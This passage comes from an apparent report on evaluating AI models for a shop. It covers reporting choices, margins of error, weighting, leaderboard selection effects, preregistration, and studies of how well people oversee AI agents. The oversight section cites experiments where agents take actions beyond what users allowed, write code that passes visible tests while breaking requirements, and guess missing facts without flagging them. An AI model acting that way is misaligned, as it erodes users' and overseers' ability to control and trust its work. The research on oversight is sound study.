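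The choice can also reverse a comparison. A second model that always solves 85% of the tasks and never solves the others would score 85% however the pipeline counts tries. It would lose to the first model on a single try, 85% to 90%, but win 85% to 59% if all five tries have to work. The shop might well prefer the second model, because staff could learn which order changes it can't handle and take those over.

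### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much reporting choices matter for current models. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, on at least one of 16 tries at a family (four per question), and on all 16 of those tries.

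| Model | Single try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 100% | 79.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 or 29.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on which score is reported. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol swapped ranks between the two scores, but their margins of error overlap too much for either score to show which is better.

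A pipeline can't calculate how often a model answers a question correctly on all 16 tries (last column) from its single-try rate (first column). If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, a single-try rate of 97.8% would give it only a 70% chance of answering correctly all 16 times. The actual rate was 92.4% because the model mostly failed the same questions every time. To report consistency, the pipeline has to run each task more than once, so someone has to request the repeated runs before the budget is spent. The shop's budget covers at most two trials per task, and only if the number of tasks is cut slightly.

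Two less visible choices also changed the models' ranking. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because the questions are harmless. If they had counted refusals, cut-off answers and software errors as correct, Claude Fable 5.2 would have risen from 73.7% to 76.9% and passed GPT-6.1 Terra, at 76.4%. The other choice is how long the models may reason. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra falls to 74.3%, below Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting. A team that needs fast, cheap replies should compare all its models at the setting it would use.

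The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and more than half of them involve images. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a support assistant would fail.

### Accuracy on these tasks or on tasks like them

A score also needs a margin of error, and the right one depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions.

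Suppose a model passes 87 of the shop's 114 Spanish tasks (76%) and gets the same result on each task every time the test is repeated. Its benchmark accuracy is then known precisely, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because another 114 tasks of the same kind might have been easier or harder.

Most models fall between this case and one where every failure is random. Let $n$ be the number of tasks and $k$ the number of tries at each. Let $W$ be the average variance between tries at the same task, and $B$ the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate. In the simplest case, the standard errors are

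$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nk}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}}$$

With invented but plausible values for the shop ($B$ = 0.12 and $W$ = 0.06), the 95% margins are:

| Tries per task | Margin for these 114 tasks | Margin for tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.5 points | ±7.8 points |
| 3 | ±2.6 points | ±6.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points | ±6.5 points |

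Repeating the same tasks quickly shrinks the margin of error for benchmark accuracy but hardly changes the one for generalized accuracy, which takes more tasks to shrink. If a pipeline reported ±1.4 after ten tries, that margin would be right for the benchmark but far too narrow for next month's customers. The choice of margin can also change the verdict. NIST's *New Report* notes that in NIST's evaluation of 22 models, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

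The shop wants generalized accuracy, since its customers won't send those exact 114 requests. Benchmark accuracy would suit a different question, such as whether an update has broken any of 20 order changes that the assistant must always get right. Once a person has decided which claim the report should make, software can calculate the margin. Even the wider margin only covers requests similar to the benchmark's. If the shop's customers ask for quite different things, no formula will account for the resulting error.

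Keller and colleagues also use a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. This statistical model gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy but needs more assumptions. It can also separate the two kinds of variance. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin questions, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but the differences between questions were larger. The two sets therefore differed in much the same way as the two imaginary models above, despite their equal averages.

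### Averages and the priorities inside them

In the shop's original comparison, model A passed 90% of the English tasks and 60% of the Spanish ones, and model B passed 78% and 76%. If English has weight $w$, A scores 60 + 30$w$ and B scores 76 + 2$w$. A therefore leads whenever English counts for more than 57% of the total, and it is up to the shop to decide whether English should count for that much.

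A pipeline can set this weight without anyone noticing. The table is based on the assumption that A and B would have the same pass rates on a second English benchmark and on a smaller set of Spanish tasks.

| How the pipeline averages | Weight of English | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language counts equally | 50% | 75.0 | **77.0** |
| Each task counts equally, after a cut from 114 to 74 Spanish tasks | 61% | **78.2** | 77.2 |
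| Each benchmark counts equally, with two in English and one in Spanish | 67% | **80.0** | 77.3 |
| Each customer counts equally | 80% | **84.0** | 77.6 |

In the second row, a cut that looked like a small loss of precision changes the winner. In the third, adding an English benchmark also changes the winner, although it was probably meant to make the evaluation more thorough. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) makes the general point that related benchmarks provide more measurements, but their combined influence needs a limit. Missing scores also change the weights. If a Spanish run crashes for one model and the software averages the remaining scores, that model gets an English-only score.

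Such reversals are common in real data. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that its ranking of models by average score depends heavily on which datasets are averaged.

One useful response is to recalculate the ranking with other weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) did this for its own leaderboard. The same four models ranked highest and the same two ranked lowest under every combined score, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. A pipeline can run this check automatically and report the weight at which the order changes, which here is 57% for English. A reader who thinks English should count for 60% would then know that the choice of weights affects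 the ranking.

If the shop needs acceptable service in both languages, it could require at least 75% in each instead of using an average. B would pass with 78% and 76%, and A would fail. But B's 76% in Spanish has a margin of about eight points, so its true rate could be as low as 68%. If the shop requires the whole margin to lie above 75%, neither model passes. The shop therefore needs to choose both a threshold and a rule for uncertainty, and both depend on how bad it would be to release a model that falls short.

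### What published results leave out

Someone reading a published score usually can't check how its authors made these choices. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used 52 papers and 10 interviews to work out what a report on an evaluation should contain. They then built a tool that monitors public records covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. (These counts are from the paper's abstract. The body gives 12 interviews and 101,955 results.)

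The tool treats each combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric as one entry. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing from 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

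The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on the team's list, which includes its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. Scores were always reported, but often without the facts a reader would need to interpret them. Some of the missing details may be in papers or logs that the tool doesn't read, so the figures may overstate how much was never written down.

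Readers can rarely compare sources, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of them (51.9%). Among all pairs with results from more than one party, a broader group, the share was only 7.2%. The threshold ignores sampling error, and a gap of five points can easily arise by chance on a test with 200 questions. Still, a reader who finds two different scores will seldom have the settings needed to explain the difference.

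This is the easiest reporting problem for a pipeline to solve. It sets the temperature, the answer limit and the model version itself, so it can copy them into the report without human input. It can also label each score with its source, benchmark, subset and metric. In one of the paper's examples, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is actually accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as published by one index. With the same kind of label, the shop's employee could see which part of a benchmark the pipeline had used.

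### Publishing only the best result

Readers also can't see unpublished results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into a score for each language model. Developers could test unreleased versions privately without putting every version on the public leaderboard. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

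As in the earlier example of picking the best of five prompts, luck makes the best of many scores too high on average:

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

Here $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$, and all $N$ versions are equally good on average. To see the effect in practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

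LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because the result depended on a spread that the researchers had picked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points from ten versions in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena's own estimate is around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

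A rough calculation gives a figure between these estimates. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good versions had margins of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes per version would reduce this error. The operators are probably right that the larger simulated gains overstate the effect of luck, but an error of 10 or 20 points can still move a model past several others.

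New votes correct the luck in a published score, but they don't reveal the other 26 versions. A developer with many attempts can also find the version that suits Chatbot Arena's voters best, which is a real advantage that new votes can't remove. The operators consider this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but readers who want to know how good a company's models are in general have reason to be cautious.

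The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models, largely because they defined "open" differently. The study reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% for all open models, which is close to the sum of the study's two figures. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product.

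The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions of a model and see the results privately. If a model collected its votes before release, the leaderboard now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Likewise, if the shop's pipeline keeps the best of several prompts, the shop should test that prompt on new tasks before anyone relies on its score.

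### Fixing the choices before the scores exist

Preregistration addresses these problems by having researchers publicly commit to their methods before they collect data. Medicine has long required this for clinical trials, and psychology adopted it after many of its findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

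Honest researchers can produce unreliable results like these. Vaccaro explains that researchers make many defensible decisions, often without spelling them out, about which data to exclude or which outcome to analyse. With so many possible analyses, some will show an effect by chance, even if nobody is looking for one. She argues that the danger is greater with language models because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. In a demonstration, she tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. She varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some versions the estimates shifted strongly towards the number, in some they didn't shift, and in some they shifted away from it. A researcher could have published any of these results with a reasonable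 description of the method.

Having a person approve a finished report is a weak safeguard for a similar reason. An employee could sincerely approve weights based on customer numbers if they prefer model A, or equal weights if they prefer model B. A second reader wouldn't help much, since both reports are accurate and neither would look suspicious.

No study seems to have compared approval before and after the scores are known in an evaluation pipeline. Evidence from other fields suggests that approval beforehand reduces selective reporting, but it isn't conclusive. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if they reported less selectively. The difference could also arise because more careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

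Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) ran a more direct test in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, with no real tendency towards either day. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Whenever a combination produced a false result on one model, the team checked whether it also did so on the next model released. The false result did not carry over in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

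A result that depends on tuned settings often disappears on a new test, though about a quarter of these false results appeared again. Thomas and colleagues conclude that researchers should commit to a method and then apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet, because with an existing model someone could run the whole analysis and then "preregister" it. The shop can't wait for the next model, but its pipeline can save the reporting choices with a timestamp and show in the log that no scored run came earlier.

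Researchers can still do small trial runs under Vaccaro's template, but they should disclose them, including how many prompts they tried. They can also explore the data afterwards, as long as they label the findings as exploratory. If the employee notices after the run that one model is much better at refunds, they can report this and note that nobody had planned the comparison.

Preregistration has costs, and AI conferences don't require it. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers in other fields say that it can make projects longer and more stressful, although they recommend it overall. The shop needs much less than a scientific protocol. One-Eval's idea of confirming reporting preferences would be enough if the user did it before the run and the preferences were specific:

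| Choice | What the shop decides before the run | What software can then produce |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Whether one success is enough or every attempt must work; how refusals count | Success rates under the chosen rule and the alternatives |
| Aggregation | How much Spanish counts, or whether each language must pass separately | The averages, and the weight at which the winner changes |
| Comparison | Which models, at which speed and cost settings | Exact versions, dates, prompts and settings |
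| Threshold | The lowest acceptable rate, and whether the margin of error must lie above it | Whether each model meets it |
| Scope of the claim | These tasks only, or future requests like them | The matching margin of error |

The software can fill in the last column, draw the tables and check that every figure matches the log. A person should read the finished report for mistakes and overstated claims, such as "ready for Spanish customers". They would be checking the report against a plan, which is easier to do fairly than choosing the plan after seeing the scores.

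Sometimes a reporting choice turns out to be wrong and is worth changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows a good way to do this. One of Arena's scores measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command. An agent that never made mistakes got no credit, because the score covered only sessions where something had gone wrong. In October 2026, the operators replaced it with the number of failures per command. They announced that "many models have shifted", explained the old and new rules, and promised to publish recalculated scores. The shop can handle a late change to its metric in the same way.

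## Studies of reviewers: whether people catch errors and how to keep checks short

The shop's employee now has to confirm the parts of the objective, any cut that removes coverage, the rubric and the reporting choices. Each confirmation helps only if the employee notices errors, and people often miss them. In recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers caught from one in seven to three in four of the errors, depending largely on the task and on what they could see.

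### Automation bias and the case against human oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what software suggests instead of checking it. It leads people to miss problems the software did not flag, and to follow its wrong suggestions even when they have information that contradicts those suggestions. The employee might approve a plan that doesn't test Spanish order changes because the pipeline gave no warning. They might also accept football tickets as a substitute because the pipeline recommended them, although they know how different the shop's requests are.

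Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of software that usually works. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. An employee who types a request and goes back to answering email is in this situation. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

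In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for bad systems. He wants agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand.

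This is a strong argument against adding an "approve" button and calling the evaluation supervised. It is a weaker argument against asking a reviewer a specific question and providing the evidence needed to answer it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four displays to decide whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions would have broken a restriction set by the user, in most cases only in combination with earlier steps.

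| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log of all the steps so far | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence, with links to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, since each had only 20 users. The statements of consequences were always correct, which a real system can't guarantee. Still, reviewers with good support missed fewer than half as many unsafe actions as reviewers with an ordinary prompt. For the shop, the equivalent of the fourth display would be the statement "this plan will not show whether any model can change orders in Spanish" next to the list of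 benchmarks that led to this conclusion.

### People who edit plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a checkpoint much like One-Eval's, where people can edit a plan before the software carries it out. The 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans had a flaw.

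Of the participants who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. One plan put two currency trades into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. A tutorial had explained this rule to the participants who could edit, but editing raised the share of correct outcomes only from 0% to between 10% and 13%.

Editing also damaged good plans. The three sound plans started with the top score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the edited plans without further supervision. The earlier calculation about reviewing the shop's benchmark plan assumed that the employee spoils one sound plan in twenty, but the rate in the alarm task was closer to one in five.

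Supervising the execution helped most in the task of planning a trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate was 6% when nobody could intervene and 23% when people could correct each action. Across all six tasks, 54% of outcomes were correct with no human involvement and 56% when people were involved in both planning and execution, which is no real difference. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

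The trust figures slightly understate people's judgment. The flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to the right outcome 78% of the time without any human help, so participants had some reason to trust it. More importantly, the researchers had invented the tasks, so participants could look for technical flaws but had no purpose of their own to compare the plan with. An employee who knows that half the release decision concerns Spanish has a better chance of noticing that a plan omits it.

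### Magentic-UI and the effect of a reasonable-looking process

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a web-browsing agent that lets the user edit its plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a test on 162 questions in which a language model played the user. This simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, and its help raised the share of correct answers from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked it for help in only 10% of tasks. This suggests that a little input from someone with the right information can improve accuracy a lot. But a simulated user never gets bored or distracted, and this one also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none.

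Real users did less well in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. An evaluation pipeline makes the same kind of assumption when it picks a representative subset for the user.

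The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so those shown with the list may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

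The third study compared an improved version of the list with Magentic-UI's normal display. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% with the list. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small gain came from two fewer false alarms. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

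Green ticks may have caused some of this extra confidence. A requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as complete, even if the record was wrong. The "direct" marks in the shop's coverage table could mislead the employee in the same way, which is another reason to show a sample item for each mark.

### Errors that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied silent errors directly. They gave each of 36 people six small programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the visible tests. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

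Participants found and fixed the problem in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's stated confidence can't be used to tell whether a review worked. Time was a better sign. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

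Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. These results support asking the head of the Spanish support team, rather than whoever has used the pipeline most, to check the Spanish part of the plan.

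The study also included tasks where the visible tests failed. Right after such a failure, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects. When they did one task with correct code in between, they caught 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the alertness a failure produces may not last long.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding assistant approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

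A 97% approval rate could come from careful or careless reviewers. If 990 of 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the commands and stops the ten dangerous ones, while someone who never reads the prompts approves 100% and stops none. Similarly, a 39% rejection rate for plans does not show that users are good at finding errors, because many may want something different from what the plan offers. But catching that mismatch is much of the reason to have a person review a benchmark plan, so the figure is encouraging for checkpoints at the planning stage.

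To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also used the result to defend replacing most of these prompts in its product with an automatic check.

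That automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If people and software made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. A person who reviews what an automatic check has already passed may therefore add less than their overall catch rate suggests.

Other records also point to declining attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Reviewers who became much more lenient also wrote fewer comments, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. These patterns suggest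 that better agent code doesn't fully explain the rise in approvals, though the agents may have improved during the study.

People often bypass prompts that become a nuisance. In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Users who approve more actions automatically may still supervise the agent, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

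### Keeping the check short

A pipeline can collect its questions and ask them together, as two of the 12 participants in the *Magentic-UI* study requested. Nobody seems to have compared one grouped review with the same questions spread over a session, but the drop in refusals after 50 prompts is a good reason to avoid long series of questions. The shop's screen could combine the questions about coverage, the cuts to fit the budget and how much weight to give Spanish. The questions with the most at stake should come first, in case the employee stops reading. Questions that depend on the trial run, such as the final wording of the rubric, need a second group after the run.

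An editable plan lets people do more than approve or reject it. Users of Magentic-UI mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. Some disliked having to approve a plan again after requesting the change themselves. He and colleagues found that free editing can also damage a plan. A sensible compromise is to let the employee edit settings that depend on the evaluation's purpose, such as languages, weights and thresholds, and have the software rebuild the technical steps. After each edit, the pipeline can rerun its checks and show the effect, for example "removing this benchmark leaves no test of refusals".

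Each benchmark should come with a reason for including it and a statement of what it leaves out. A reason alone may do harm, because plausible explanations led many people to accept wrong answers. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the list of assumptions, and one liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends showing missing evidence as a gap. For the shop, an entry might read: "tau-bench, retail: tests order changes in English; has only about seven requests that the model should refuse."

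The pipeline may miss gaps when it writes these entries, so the employee should still settle the rows of the coverage table before seeing the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this kind of step, in which people record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation, among ways to keep reviewers engaged.

If the shop repeats the evaluation every month, the pipeline could show only what has changed since the last approved run. Three Magentic-UI participants asked for plan changes to be easier to see. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a related idea, in which an approval applies within a stated boundary and the system requests approval again only when an action goes beyond it. This reduced unnecessary prompts. No study seems to have tested whether people catch more errors when they see only the changes. Showing only changes would hide any error that had already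 been approved. An unchanged plan can also go out of date, for instance when the shop starts selling in Portugal. The employee should therefore see the whole plan from time to time, and always when the objective changes.

For decisions that are easy to reverse, the pipeline can act on a default and let the employee undo it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk actions, while high-impact ones need approval first. This recommendation is untested, but users seem to agree with it. Half of the Magentic-UI participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. In the shop's evaluation, the pipeline could choose the report's layout or remove eight random tasks this way. Being able to undo a decision helps only if someone looks at it, so the pipeline should list its defaults in the report.

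People can also set rules in advance, but the rules need to decide some cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. Compared with people who approved every action, this group saw fewer prompts (10.9 instead of 18), but its rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower. The total time it spent, including setting the rules, was not reliably lower.

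The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. A pipeline should therefore offer the employee a rule that it can apply without asking again, such as "remove tasks at random as long as the margin of error stays below eight points".

### Whether these results apply to evaluation pipelines

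No published study seems to measure how often people catch errors at a checkpoint inside an evaluation pipeline. The team running the evaluation would have to rely on results from other tasks, which vary widely.

| What people reviewed | How common errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts from a coding agent (Anthropic) | One planted command per session | 14% |
| Code that passed its visible tests (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Silent defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
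| Single actions, with an ordinary prompt (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) | Half of the actions | 45% |
| Finished answers from a web agent (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Single actions, with the consequence stated (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*) | Half of the actions | 76% |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of errors in the study where errors were rarest. The rarity may explain the result, because reviewers who know that half of the cases are bad will look harder than people who see one problem a month. The shop's error rate is probably between those two, since One-Eval got the configuration wrong for 14% of the requests that reached the configuration stage.

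The results probably apply best to configuration, because a wrong subset or field mapping looks much like code that passes its tests. The shop's employee knows less about datasets than most of these participants knew about programming, so the catch rate for such errors may be lower than 39%.

These experiments are less informative about coverage, where the employee has information that the software lacks, because nearly all the participants worked on tasks that someone else had chosen. Studies of developers at work are closer to the shop's situation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers plan with the agent before it starts, because agents left alone often fill gaps in the request badly. But that study relied on developers' own accounts and did not count errors.

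Even a low catch rate can justify reviewing coverage. With the earlier invented figures, a 15-minute review saves about an hour of staff time even if the reviewer catches only 14% of errors. Spoiling sound plans is a bigger threat than missing errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors but spoils more than about one sound plan in seven, the review wastes more staff time than it saves. People spoiled plans more often than that in the alarm task, so a team that relies on edits should measure how often its own reviewers do this.

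### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A team can measure both rates by planting errors. It changes one thing in each of several sound benchmark plans, mixes them with unchanged plans and sends them all to reviewers through the normal screen. One plan might leave out a language, another use airline tasks for a retail shop, and a third give Spanish a fifth of the weight instead of the half set in the objective. The pipeline records the planted errors and removes them before any model runs. Reviewers should know that the team sometimes does this, but not when.

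If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. This is enough to show that the review is far better than clicking without reading, but not whether a new review screen is better than the old one. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either way would take around 90 planted errors. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%, a team would need about 150 errors for each screen. A team that runs two evaluations a year can't plant that many, but a company that sells the pipeline to hundreds of customers could.

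The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who see an error in every second plan will be unusually alert. With so few errors, the test takes longer, so the team may have to accept a wide interval for the detection rate or collect results over several months. The team should also record how long each review takes and whether the reviewer's correction was right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring both, along with detection, mental load and whether the system recovers from the error.

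As with LLM judges, the team should report reviewers' results separately for each type of error. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 missing languages but only two of 20 wrong subsets, the team could keep the question about languages and replace the one about subsets with an automatic check.
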